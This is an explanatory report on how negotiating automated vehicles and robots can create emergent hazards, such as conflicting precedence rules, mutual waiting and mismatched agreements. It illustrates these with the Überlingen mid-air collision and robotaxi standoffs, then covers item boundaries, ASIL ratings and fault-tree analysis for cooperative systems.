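# Safety of vehicles and robots that negotiate with each other: how hazards arise and how to check for them before deployment

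## What it means for machines to negotiate, on board and off board

Automated vehicles, drones and mobile robots often need the same stretch of road, aisle or air at the same moment. Human drivers decide who goes first using traffic rules, eye contact and hand gestures. One machine can instead send its plan to another by radio. The other accepts it, refuses it or sends back a different one, and both then move according to the result. Engineers call this exchange negotiation or, on the road, manoeuvre coordination.

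The main reason to let machines negotiate is efficiency. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, starts from the problem that road users who are unsure what others will do drive slower and wait for bigger gaps before they merge. A message with a neighbouring vehicle's planned path removes much of that uncertainty. But an agreement also changes how the vehicles move, and two machines that are each safe alone can agree on manoeuvres that lead to a collision or a standstill. Safety engineers have traditionally analysed one machine at a time, which does not reveal these outcomes.

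### On-board and off-board negotiation

Machines negotiate when they exchange messages and arrive at a joint plan, and at least one party could have refused or proposed something else. In on-board negotiation, the machines reach agreement among themselves, each running its own decision logic. In off-board negotiation, a system or person outside the machines makes part of the decision. This may be a fleet server, a traffic service, a remote operator or a roadside unit (a fixed station that senses traffic and exchanges messages with vehicles). On the road, both forms depend on V2X, the radio link between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks.

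*Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026) describes a road example of on-board negotiation. A car under automated highway control received a message that a neighbouring car intended to cut in. It slowed to open a gap, and the other car merged.

*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-board negotiation at a crossing built at 1:10 scale, where the cars work out what is physically possible and a central controller sets the order. Each approaching car calculates a speed profile from its own physical limits and sends it to the controller. The controller compares the profile with the bookings it already holds and replies with the times at which the car may enter and leave each part of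 the crossing. If the profile fits those times, the car has its slot; otherwise, it computes a later profile and tries again. The exchange has to converge because the controller can only push a car later. A car that runs out of road before it has a slot triggers a backup mode.

The same division exists away from roads. Two warehouse robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle can compare their distances to the nearest passing bay and agree which one reverses, or a fleet server can reserve the aisle for one and make the other wait at the entrance. Two drones on crossing courses can agree by radio that one climbs while the other keeps its height, or a traffic service that has both flight plans can offer one operator a later take-off.

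Where the decision is made affects safety. When machines decide on board, possibly no machine sees the whole scene, and the agreement depends on the compatibility of two pieces of software that may come from rival manufacturers. An off-board system can see all the machines, but they all depend on it and on their link to it. Its view is also not guaranteed to be better than theirs. ETSI points out that a roadside station generally perceives the local situation better than the vehicles do, while a central cloud system has no sensors on the spot and relies on the data that vehicles and roadside equipment send it.

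### A lane change in three messages

In an invented example, two automated cars negotiate on board. Car A is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and has to move into the next lane ahead of car C, which is behind it in that lane, driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). C gains 5 metres on A every second, so the gap between them shrinks while they exchange messages.

The exchange follows a pattern for cooperative lane changes in 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025), a technical report from an association of car and telecommunications companies:

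1. Declaration: A broadcasts the manoeuvre it intends, with timing and speed.
2. Support: C processes the request and replies that it will take part, with timing of its own.
3. Confirmation: A informs C that it will start the manoeuvre, or that it will not, and when.

Standards documents call A the "host" or "subject" vehicle and C the "remote" or "target" vehicle. Working protocols also use more than three messages. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), cars that are not negotiating still broadcast their planned path at least once a second, and cars carrying out a manoeuvre send status messages every 100 milliseconds. Each coordination message includes identifiers for the cars and the manoeuvre, so that simultaneous negotiations do not get mixed up. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026) covers timeouts, after which a car that has had no reply drops the attempt.

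Designers choose how far each car relies on the other's messages. C can act on A's messages alone, or it can check them against its own cameras and radar and break off the maneuver at any point. 5GAA's analysis assumes the worst case, in which C relies heavily on A's processing and decisions. ETSI's version of the lane change is more cautious on A's side, because A moves only once its own sensors confirm the gap.

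### Four classes of cooperation

Not every message between vehicles is a negotiation. Such messages are usually sorted using J3216, a four-class scheme from the engineering standards body SAE International. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) is the latest revision, but the definitions below come from the 2021 edition, as reproduced in an online glossary by the EU-funded project FAME. The lane change looks different in each class.

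Class A is status sharing, which FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) sums up as "Here I am, and here is what I see." Car A broadcasts its position and speed, which C may use or ignore. The cars make no agreement that could be unsafe, so the hazard is that C reacts to false or late data.

In Class B, intent sharing, A also transmits its plan to change lanes. Under the definition in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), C does not have to act on this. There is still no agreement, but A's software may wrongly infer one if C slows for an unrelated reason just after A sends its plan.

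The three-message exchange belongs to Class C, agreement-seeking. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes this class by what a message may contain. A car may now propose what the other should do, as well as state what it will do itself. This is the big change for safety, because car A may now steer into a gap that would be too short if car C did not brake. If C cannot brake as hard as it declared, the agreement itself has put A in danger. The two cars may also differ on what counts as safe. In ETSI's example, a car joining a motorway accepts a time to collision (the time until impact if neither car changes course or speed) of under one second, while the car already there is set to keep more than one second. C's answer may also be only implied. In the basic scheme that ETSI describes, C changes its broadcast path and A has to interpret the change as acceptance, because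 C never sends an explicit yes or no.

As a safeguard, the Class C definition allows a party to depart from the plan and requires every party to drive competently whatever the others do. SAE's 2025 scope statement similarly says that nothing in the document should suggest automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Applied strictly, the safeguard means A must stay safe even if C fails to brake. A therefore cannot use the gap until it has opened, which loses some of the time the negotiation was meant to save, so designers will be constantly tempted to relax the requirement.

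Class D is prescriptive cooperation. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) gives the receiver's part as "I will do as directed." The receiver follows certain commands under a prior understanding that it will obey them, whether or not it is willing. A roadside unit could order C to slow and A to move over; SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a similar motorway merge. Automated valet parking goes further. In 5GAA's description, the garage plans the path, sends the car new driving values about every 10 milliseconds and renews its permission to drive every 100 milliseconds. The car travels at no more than 10 km/h. When one party issues all the orders, there is no risk that A and C will form incompatible plans, but a mistake by that party reaches every car at once, and the cars are less likely to refuse. Under ETSI's approach, the receiving vehicle would still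 check an instruction before passing it to the driving software.

Only Class C is negotiation in the full sense. Class D also matters here because off-board systems can easily become Class D in practice. If cars never refuse a system's suggestions, those suggestions function as orders.

### Hazard, failure and emergent hazard

A failure occurs when a part or program doesn't do what its designers intended, as when a radio goes dead or a brake valve sticks. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as C approaching A too fast to brake in time. Failures cause many hazards, but a hazard can also arise when everything works as designed.

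An emergent hazard is a dangerous state of the group that arises from interaction between machines, even if no machine has failed. Suppose the support message from C contains a time. A's software treats it as the time when the gap will be open, but C's software uses it for the time when C begins to slow. A therefore steers into the gap before it has opened, even though both programs run as written.

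Hazards include deadlock, in which vehicles wait for each other and none moves, as well as crashes. In *COSAFE*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe two automated cars whose paths conflict at a junction without signals. A separate safety program takes over each car and prevents the collision, but then each car waits for the other. They attribute such cases to decisions that are "locally reasonable yet jointly incompatible", and propose an off-board remedy in which a roadside unit sees both cars and assigns one of them to go.

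### Two standards written around one vehicle

Car manufacturers work mainly with two international safety standards, whose definitions Koopman and Widen (2024) set out side by side in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. One of these, ISO 26262, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the "item", the system under analysis. Engineers rate each hazard using hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Koopman and Widen note that this approach assumes a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe.

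ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption does not hold. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A vehicle can work as built and still be unsafe because its specification is incomplete or its technology is inadequate, as when a sensor's range is too short for the vehicle's speed.

In ISO 21448, a hazard comes from hazardous behaviour "at the vehicle level", and the safety goals of ISO 26262 apply at the same level. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) states that neither ISO 26262 nor the analysis techniques it recommends were designed with several vehicles in mind.

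Sources disagree somewhat about how much this matters. 5GAA accepts that a V2X function extends beyond the car, into networks, roadside sensors and other vehicles, but argues that people always experience its behaviour at the level of a vehicle, so the standard's notion of an item still applies. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (2021) instead adds an item for the cooperating system as a whole, alongside one for each type of vehicle.

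The second approach, defining an item for the whole system, seems better for emergent hazards. Stretching the item brings the radio link and the roadside unit into the analysis, but the analysis would still miss the misread time in the support message, since nothing malfunctions. One could classify the misreading under ISO 21448 as an incomplete specification, but A and C each meet their own specifications, and the omission lies between the two. An item for the whole system at least makes somebody responsible for looking there. However, they would need to know how all the vehicles work inside, and 5GAA lists industrial secrecy among the reasons manufacturers will not share that information.

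### Use in 2026

Central software has directed commercial fleets of warehouse robots for years. On public roads, negotiation is still largely confined to trials, and what ordinary buyers can get is mostly Class A. The clearest figures are from China, where 344,000 new passenger cars, or 4.03% of the market, had factory-fitted cellular V2X in the first half of 2026, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a newspaper report on plans to make V2X radios compulsory there. The functions it describes are mainly warnings, for instance of a crashed car ahead or of a vehicle crossing from behind an obstruction. A radio that can warn is necessary for negotiation but not sufficient. The number of radios will probably grow quickly, since a draft Chinese standard would require them in new commercial coaches and trucks, and India plans to require them in all motor vehicles from October 2028.

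The message standards are only partly ready. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) covers exchanges between vehicles, but it is a first edition. ETSI's counterpart was unfinished in mid-2026. Farina and colleagues' mini-cars used general-purpose internet messaging instead.

Chiang (2026), in *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving*, reports that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota have demonstrated prototype systems that link cars with road infrastructure. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu tested their cut-in on a proving ground with a prototype car. According to Farina and colleagues, field trials of cooperative crossings typically involve two or three vehicles and a single crossing under tightly controlled conditions. Their own four mini-cars, with a top speed of 1 m/s, ran without a collision for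 more than an hour, until a battery ran flat.

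## How machines that are each safe produce an unsafe encounter

Few road vehicles negotiate yet, so there is almost no accident record for those that do. Aviation has one, because airliners have long carried computers that coordinate evasive manoeuvres by radio. Robotaxis from rival companies have also begun to block each other in city streets. These cases and the invented lane change illustrate five ways in which individually safe machines can create a hazard together. Two authorities may give conflicting instructions. Each machine may wait for the other. The machines may hold different versions of what they agreed, or one of them may be unable to do what it declared. Many machines may also depend on one service that fails or becomes overloaded. A single accident can involve several of these.

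### Conflicting instructions

Suppose a roadside unit has authority over the stretch of road where cars A and C are negotiating:

1. A and C agree that C will slow down from 30 m/s and that A will move in ahead of it.
2. The roadside unit, which has not received their messages, detects a truck close behind C and orders C to keep its speed.
3. C's software ranks roadside orders above agreements with other cars, so C stops slowing.
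4. A still holds a valid agreement and steers into the lane, while C gains on it by up to 5 metres every second.

The agreement and the order were each reasonable given the information behind them. The danger arises because the two are combined and A has no information about which one C prioritizes.

### The Überlingen collision

A conflict of this type killed 71 people on the night of 1 July 2002. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154M with 60 passengers was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Their paths crossed at right angles at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, where Swiss controllers in Zurich handled the traffic under an agreement with Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

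Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without ground equipment. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the TCAS computer queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time left until the closest approach. At that altitude it warns the pilots when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. This is close to on-board negotiation, except that human pilots carry out the result.

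The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. To keep the two aircraft the required distance apart, he needed to give the Tupolev an order to descend no later than 21:33:49. He gave it at 21:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision, and mentioned crossing traffic. Seven seconds after he began speaking, just as the Tupolev's pilots pushed the nose down, the TCAS computers issued advisories for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

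The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, followed the advisory and descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The pilot flying pulled back on the control column, and the descent briefly stopped steepening. When the controller repeated the order to descend, the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to their right, and at 36,000 feet, but it was to their left and already descending.

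As the aircraft converged, both TCAS computers strengthened their original advisories. The Boeing's crew heard "increase descent" and, 14 seconds later, the Tupolev's crew heard "increase climb". TCAS can also reverse an advisory, but neither computer did. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone aboard.

The BFU found no technical defects in either aircraft and no evidence of a TCAS malfunction. It named the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the advisory as the immediate causes. As an underlying cause, it found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the Boeing operator's manual drew on US guidance that put the advisory first. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system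 a "backup" to air traffic control, and the FAA notes that a reader could take this to mean that the controller always had priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national authorities and equipment makers had interpreted the international rules differently because the rules were ambiguous.

The aircraft collided because one crew put the controller first and the other put TCAS first. Either ranking would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had used it. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both had put TCAS first, one would have climbed while the other descended.

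There were still good reasons to choose TCAS. An advisory appears only after the controller's separation has broken down, when there may be no time to clarify anything by radio. Also, only TCAS gives the two aircraft coordinated instructions. On 1 October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whether a contrary order comes before, during or after it, unless doing so is too dangerous. In 2004 the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. ICAO has since given advisories precedence over contrary orders, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a reference site for pilots.

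### From crews to automated parties

Cars need a shared ranking too. Two manufacturers can rank roadside orders and agreements between cars in opposite ways, as the two operators' manuals did. Each could test its own cars thoroughly without noticing a problem.

The controller also didn't know what the aircraft had arranged, because he learned of an advisory only if a crew told him by radio. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, and he didn't hear it. The BFU therefore recommended developing an automatic link that sends advisories to controllers. A roadside unit would likewise need to receive the agreements between cars before issuing orders that could break them.

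The order in which instructions arrive may also matter for machines. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. Software can have the same weakness if it commits to the first plan it accepts and treats a later one as an error.

The discussion in the cockpit has no equivalent in software. The pilots were uncertain and under time pressure, and hearing the order a second time confirmed their decision. The copilot who questioned it had no official role and was ignored. Software applies its ranking of instructions within a fraction of a second, and repeating an order gives it no extra weight unless a programmer has arranged for that. A precedence rule is therefore easier to enforce among machines than among pilots, who need training and may still hesitate. But a wrong ranking in software will produce the same wrong action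 in every similar encounter, and designers have to build in a check for contradictory instructions because there is no copilot to point them out.

Cars, unlike airliners, can also stop. Stopping often resolves a conflict safely in a garage, but on a motorway it may create another conflict with traffic approaching at 30 m/s.

### Mutual waiting

Two vehicles can deadlock even when each follows a sensible rule, such as "do not enter until the other vehicle has made room", because neither rule includes a way to break the tie. Adding a time limit may not help. If both vehicles give up waiting after the same interval, both move forward, detect each other and stop again. Computer scientists use the term "livelock" for this variant, in which the parties keep acting but make no progress.

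Something similar seems to have happened in Austin, Texas, in October 2026, when three driverless taxis from three companies got stuck in a narrow street lined with parked cars. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology site's post on the news portal 凤凰网. A Waymo Jaguar and a Zoox met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab became involved. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way. The Cybercab repeatedly moved back and forth without clearing the jam.

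The account of the standoff rests on a bystander's video and description, and no major news outlet appears to have covered it. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post about an encounter between the same three makes of car, credits the footage to pedestrians and doesn't name the city. Without the cars' logs, outsiders cannot tell what each car was waiting for or whether remote operators stepped in. The claim in the 凤凰网 post that the cars' decisions had deadlocked is plausible, but it is an inference from the pictures.

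According to the same post, robotaxis from different companies have no way to communicate, so the cars in Austin could only watch each other move and were not negotiating in the full sense. A radio link would have let them propose and accept a solution, but they would still have needed a shared rule for breaking ties, such as that the car closer to a gap reverses.

Another standoff may have started with an ordinary driving error by one car. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays a passenger's account of a Waymo that turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the passenger's Cybercab. The Cybercab could not back away because a second Waymo had pulled up behind it.

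Even cars from the same manufacturer can fail to resolve a conflict between them. In December 2025, three Waymos got stuck on a dead-end street in San Francisco. Carscoops reports that two of them made contact and that an employee had to clear the scene. All three cars presumably ran much the same software. Identical rules can make a tie more likely, because two cars in mirror-image positions will take the same action.

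### A blocked street and a collision

The harm in Austin was a blocked street. The cars were stationary or moving at walking pace, and the caution that prevented collisions also kept them stuck. A safety analysis should record blockage and collision as separate hazards, because measures against one can worsen the other. For example, making cars more assertive would shorten standoffs but increase the chance that two cars move into the same space.

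Cars stuck in a traffic jam may touch as they try to free themselves, as two Waymos did in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that residents also could not leave their driveways, which would be a serious problem in a fire.

A blocked road can also delay an ambulance. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin obstructed paramedics on their way to a shooting in which a gunman killed three people and injured 15. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that Waymo and emergency officials confirmed this. The ambulance had to find another route, although The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that this did not significantly hinder the response. Three cars that cannot get past each other would be harder for an ambulance crew to move than that single car.

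Finally, waiting can be dangerous. If A slows down in its lane while waiting for C's answer, the drivers behind A have to react to an unexpected obstacle. Two drones that hover while waiting for each other drain their batteries.

### Different versions of one agreement

A machine's "belief" about an agreement is what its software has stored. Two machines can store different things without either being faulty, as when A and C read the time in the support message differently. They can also differ on when a promise expires. Suppose C promises to hold the gap open for four seconds, counting from when it sends the message, but A counts from when it finishes processing the message, half a second later. For the last half-second of A's count, A's software still treats the gap as reserved, while C has begun to speed up and close it. A similar mismatch can occur when a message is lost, or when each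 car matches the other's reply to the wrong manoeuvre.

At Überlingen, the controller considered the conflict solved once the Tupolev started down, and he turned to another aircraft. He believed the Boeing was still at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev was leaving that height, but the TCAS computers had assigned the descent to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" 13 seconds before the collision. According to the BFU, the first part of the message was unintelligible because both pilots transmitted at once, and the rest coincided with a call on the controller's other frequency.

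Nobody on the ground knew the message had not gotten through. The crew had made the report that procedure required, and the controller had no reason to expect one.

### Declarations that turn out to be wrong

The parties can also agree on the same plan and still be in danger because one of them cannot carry it out. When C offers its support, it may declare how hard it can brake, and A uses that figure to decide how small a gap it can accept. The figure may come from a test on a dry road with new tyres, whereas C is now fully loaded and the road is wet. C brakes as hard as it can and A moves over at the agreed moment, but the gap is smaller than A calculated.

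This can happen even if C has no defect, because a figure can be correct when engineers enter it and wrong an hour later.

The designers of TCAS made a comparable assumption about pilots. According to the FAA, they expected crews to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds of an advisory. At Überlingen, the Boeing took more than twice as long, reaching that rate 12 seconds after the captain switched off the autopilot. The BFU still judged that the crew had reacted correctly, and it did not list the delay among the causes.

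### Dependence on one service

The last mechanism concerns off-board negotiation:

1. A fleet relies on one server, roadside unit or team of operators for decisions that the machines cannot make alone.
2. The service fails, or an unusual event causes many machines to ask for help at the same time.
3. Each machine that gets no answer adopts its fallback, usually by slowing down or stopping.
4. The stopped machines block each other and the traffic around them, which leads to more requests.

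Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, but it is much less reasonable when dozens of cars stop on the same few streets, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

A service can become overloaded with very little traffic. The Zurich controller was responsible for three aircraft, the two that collided and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. He had to move between two workstations with separate radio frequencies. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years on quiet nights. The BFU considered the workload manageable in itself. But maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the backup had a defect, so the controller spent the critical minutes trying to reach Friedrichshafen by phone.

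During the maintenance, his radar display also stopped showing visual warnings of approaching conflicts. He did not know this, and nothing on the screen indicated it. A controller in Karlsruhe received such a warning on his own system at 21:33:24, 25 seconds before the last moment at which an ordinary instruction could have kept the aircraft properly apart. He tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The FAA points out that he could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate first with the controller responsible.

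An off-board service that has partly failed can be more dangerous than one that has stopped completely, because those who depend on it carry on as before. A backup has to work during the failure it is meant to cover, and testing each component separately will not show that it does.

### Which of these hazards are emergent?

Trouble that involves many machines is emergent only if a machine on its own would not have had it. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes 23 Waymos in San Francisco lined up behind a van that had apparently parked in their lane. The cars would not cross a double solid line to get past. A single Waymo would have been stuck there as well, so the size of the fleet made the obstruction longer without creating a new hazard. In the Austin standoff, by contrast, any one of the three cars could presumably have driven down the street if the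 other two had been absent.

A stricter test is whether a careful engineer with only one machine's specification could have found the hazard. For a wrong braking figure, the engineer largely could have. C's engineers can ask what happens if their car transmits too high a value, and A's can ask what happens if theirs receives one, which are both routine questions. Severity is harder to rate, because C's engineers don't know how much another manufacturer's car will reduce its margin in response.

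Engineers can see some of the risk of depending on a service by analysing one machine. Any competent engineer would list loss of contact as a possible failure, and stopping at the roadside would look like an adequate response. But analysing one car doesn't show what happens when a hundred cars stop at the roadside within a minute.

The Überlingen conflict is harder to classify. Someone examining a single cockpit could have asked what the pilots should do if the controller and TCAS disagreed, and would have found no clear answer in the manuals. That person might well have decided that the pilots should obey the controller, who normally has the wider view of the traffic. This rule is defensible for one aircraft but becomes lethal when the other aircraft follows TCAS instead. The collision was also not purely a case of safe parts combining badly, because the controller acted too late, equipment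 on the ground was out of service, and the rules already forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, although they didn't explain what to do about a contrary order.

Mutual waiting will usually not appear in tests with human drivers, because people tend to wave, reverse or lose patience. A manufacturer can look for it by simulating several of its own cars together, but it cannot do the same for a rival's car without knowing that car's rules.

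The definition fits best when two machines work from different versions of an agreement. In the four-second promise example, A's engineers could add a margin for delay, but they could not learn from their own specification that C starts counting earlier. They would have to compare the two specifications line by line, or the two manufacturers would have to agree beforehand on when the four seconds begin.

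## Finding the hazards in the joint behaviour

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could hurt people, done while engineers can still change the design. In the car industry, engineers usually start with a list of parts and ask how each could fail. That approach would miss the hazard when two cars work as designed but misread each other, so engineers also have to analyse the cars together. They must first decide what to include in the system.

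### One car or both

ISO 26262's term for the system under analysis is the "item". In the lane change, the item could be car A alone, or cars A and C and the radio link between them.

For years the choice made little practical difference. *C-ITS Deployment in Europe* (2016) explains that the first V2X services only informed the driver, so manufacturers did not have to assess their functional safety rigorously. That changes once a message from another car can operate the brakes or steering.

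Nilsson, Bergenhem and colleagues (2013), in *Functional Safety for Cooperative Systems*, compare the two boundaries using platoons, convoys of vehicles that use radio to follow each other closely. If the item is a single vehicle, the radio link lies outside it. A lost or false message is a disturbance from the environment, like fog, that A has to cope with alone. A's engineers also cannot count the link as redundancy (a second, independent way of doing the same safety job). They have to show that A's own sensors are good enough to confirm the gap, even if C also measures it and could send A the result.

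If the item includes both cars, a radio fault is a malfunction of the item, and engineers have to rate it and guard against it, but they may also use the link as redundancy. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict requirement between two independent elements and build each to a lower integrity level, so they could split the job of confirming the gap between C's measurement and A's radar. The two cars' measurements would not be independent if both relied on satellite positions, because one satellite error could make both wrong.

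The boundary also affects who is responsible. When each vehicle is its own item, each manufacturer is clearly responsible for its own car, but nobody is responsible for the combination. When the group is the item, a safety goal for one car can become a requirement on another. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* gives the example of a car that automatically follows a manually driven leader. The goal is for the follower to accelerate in step with the leader, so the leader must not send wrong values if its acceleration sensing fails. Engineers who analysed the leader alone would have little reason to write that requirement, because the leader's driver does not need the sensor.

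In the lane change, A needs a sufficient gap, so there must be a requirement on how accurately C declares its braking. C's manufacturer would have to pay for that accuracy, largely for the benefit of people in other cars. A company that owns a whole fleet can order it, but rival companies need a contract, a standard or a regulator. This is one reason 5GAA has proposed a scheme for judging the quality of data from other companies' vehicles.

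It is sensible to use both boundaries, as *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* recommends. Engineers divide the description of a driving scenario into a part about the single vehicle and a part about the cooperation, and derive safety goals from each. They then build the model of the group from components already in the models of the individual vehicles, so that every joint requirement is assigned to a particular component in a particular car. Without that step, the analysis could produce goals such as "the cars shall keep a safe gap", which no single engineering team can implement.

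### How the boundary changes the safety level

In HARA, the rating procedure of ISO 26262, engineers combine a hazard with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the situation occurs. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm, with C3 the worst. (These ratings have nothing to do with car C.)

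A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL, the integrity level from A to D that determines how strict the development has to be. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose C promises to slow down but stays at 30 m/s. This is barely a hazard if the item is C alone, since C is driving at a steady speed in its own lane. But if the item is both cars, A may already be steering into that lane. A collision at motorway speed could kill someone (S3), cars that negotiate would change lanes on most trips (E4), and passengers would have little chance of intervening in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D, while the same behaviour would get no rating if the item were C alone.

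Nilsson and colleagues found that severity is significantly higher for a cooperative item because one event can involve several vehicles. They proposed an additional severity class and a new level, ASIL E, which manufacturers could reach with existing development procedures by dividing the requirement between redundant elements, including the radio link. ISO 26262 still has only four levels, ASIL A to D. The argument for a fifth is strongest for long convoys, because S3, the standard's highest severity class, covers both a crash that kills one person and a pile-up that kills ten. The existing scale seems adequate for two cars changing lanes.

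### Rating controllability without a driver

5GAA works through a complete rating for automated valet parking, in which a garage's computer steers empty cars to their spaces. Analysts start with what the function should do, which is to let a vehicle follow a path set by a remote operator. They then negate this with a guideword, a standard prompt such as "no", "late" or "wrong". With "wrong", the hazard is that the vehicle follows the wrong trajectory.

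The situation is a car park with pedestrians. Exposure is E4, because this occurs on every drive. Severity is S2 because the car is moving slowly, which means severe injuries that the victim will probably survive. Controllability is C2, which means that between 90% and 99% of average pedestrians could avoid harm. The three ratings add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B.

5GAA describes its method as a "Quick HARA" that gives a first, rough estimate. 5GAA reused an analysis of remotely driven cars, which had given levels from B to D, and kept only the situations that can occur in a car park. The result is rough in places. For example, the hazardous event is the car becoming an obstacle to other vehicles, but the severity and controllability ratings are about pedestrians.

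If fewer than 90% of pedestrians could avoid the car, controllability would be C3 and the result ASIL C, but it is difficult to establish how many could. At 10 km/h, the top speed in 5GAA's example, a car covers 5 metres in 1.8 seconds. An adult who is watching can probably step aside in that time, but a small child or someone bent over an open boot may not be able to.

5GAA's rating concerns a single car that goes off course. If the garage's computer sends wrong paths to several cars at once, a person who steps away from one may step in front of another. A hazard rated C2 for one car could therefore warrant C3 for the fleet.

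Under 5GAA's definition, controllability depends on the timely reactions of people, including passengers and those nearby, possibly with support from "external measures". In the lane change, hardly anyone's reactions could count, because nobody is driving A or C. A human driver behind C might avoid a second collision but could not prevent the first.

C's software might still brake in time, but whether A's engineers can count on that depends on the item's boundary. If the item is A alone, automatic braking in C looks like an external measure, which could justify a better controllability rating. If the item is both cars, C's braking is part of the item, and ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate an item without its internal safety mechanisms. With the narrow boundary, the makers of A and C could each claim a lower ASIL by relying on the other's car.

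Assigning C3 whenever nobody is driving avoids this problem, but it can leave almost every constraint with the top rating, ASIL D. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* reports that a team from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm took this approach for vehicles it was preparing for a driving competition. The vehicles were meant to run without driver intervention and had no backup systems, so the team gave every rated constraint C3. Most also got S3 and E4, so nearly all came out as ASIL D. These ratings are suitably cautious, but they do not help engineers decide what to work on first.

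### Fault trees and combined methods

After rating a hazard, engineers look for its causes, often with a fault tree. *PFL* (2023), which presents a logic for reasoning about such trees, lists the US aviation and nuclear regulators among the bodies that require them. The top of the tree is the unwanted outcome, such as A and C colliding, and the bottom consists of basic events, such as a radar fault. The gates between them show how events combine. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur.

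Engineers use the tree to find the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the outcome. In the lane change, one set might be C's brakes failing to respond and A's radar overestimating the gap. With invented rates of one brake failure per 100,000 lane changes and one radar error per 10,000, both would happen in one lane change in a billion if the two events were independent. Heavy rain could make both more likely by confusing the radar and lengthening C's braking distance, and the true figure would then be higher.

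Hussain, Ali and Hong (2023), in *Securing Safety in Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems through Fault Criticality Analysis*, extend this approach to a platoon. They argue that no single technique is sufficient for a group of machines, and combine three:

- A fault tree, five levels deep, traces a collision back to its root causes.
- A failure mode and effects analysis goes through components such as the radio, cameras and decision software, and asks how each could fail and what would follow.
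- An event tree starts from an undesired event and follows what happens depending on whether each safeguard works.

They then link the results across vehicles. An "influence" link, for example, means that a fault in one vehicle triggers a fault in another, as when the leader sends its followers a wrong acceleration command. A "supplement" link means that a safeguard against a fault in one vehicle can also protect against the same fault in another. They rank the faults by probability and effect on other faults, add safeguards, and rank them again. In their simulation, the platoon collided considerably less often after this analysis than before.

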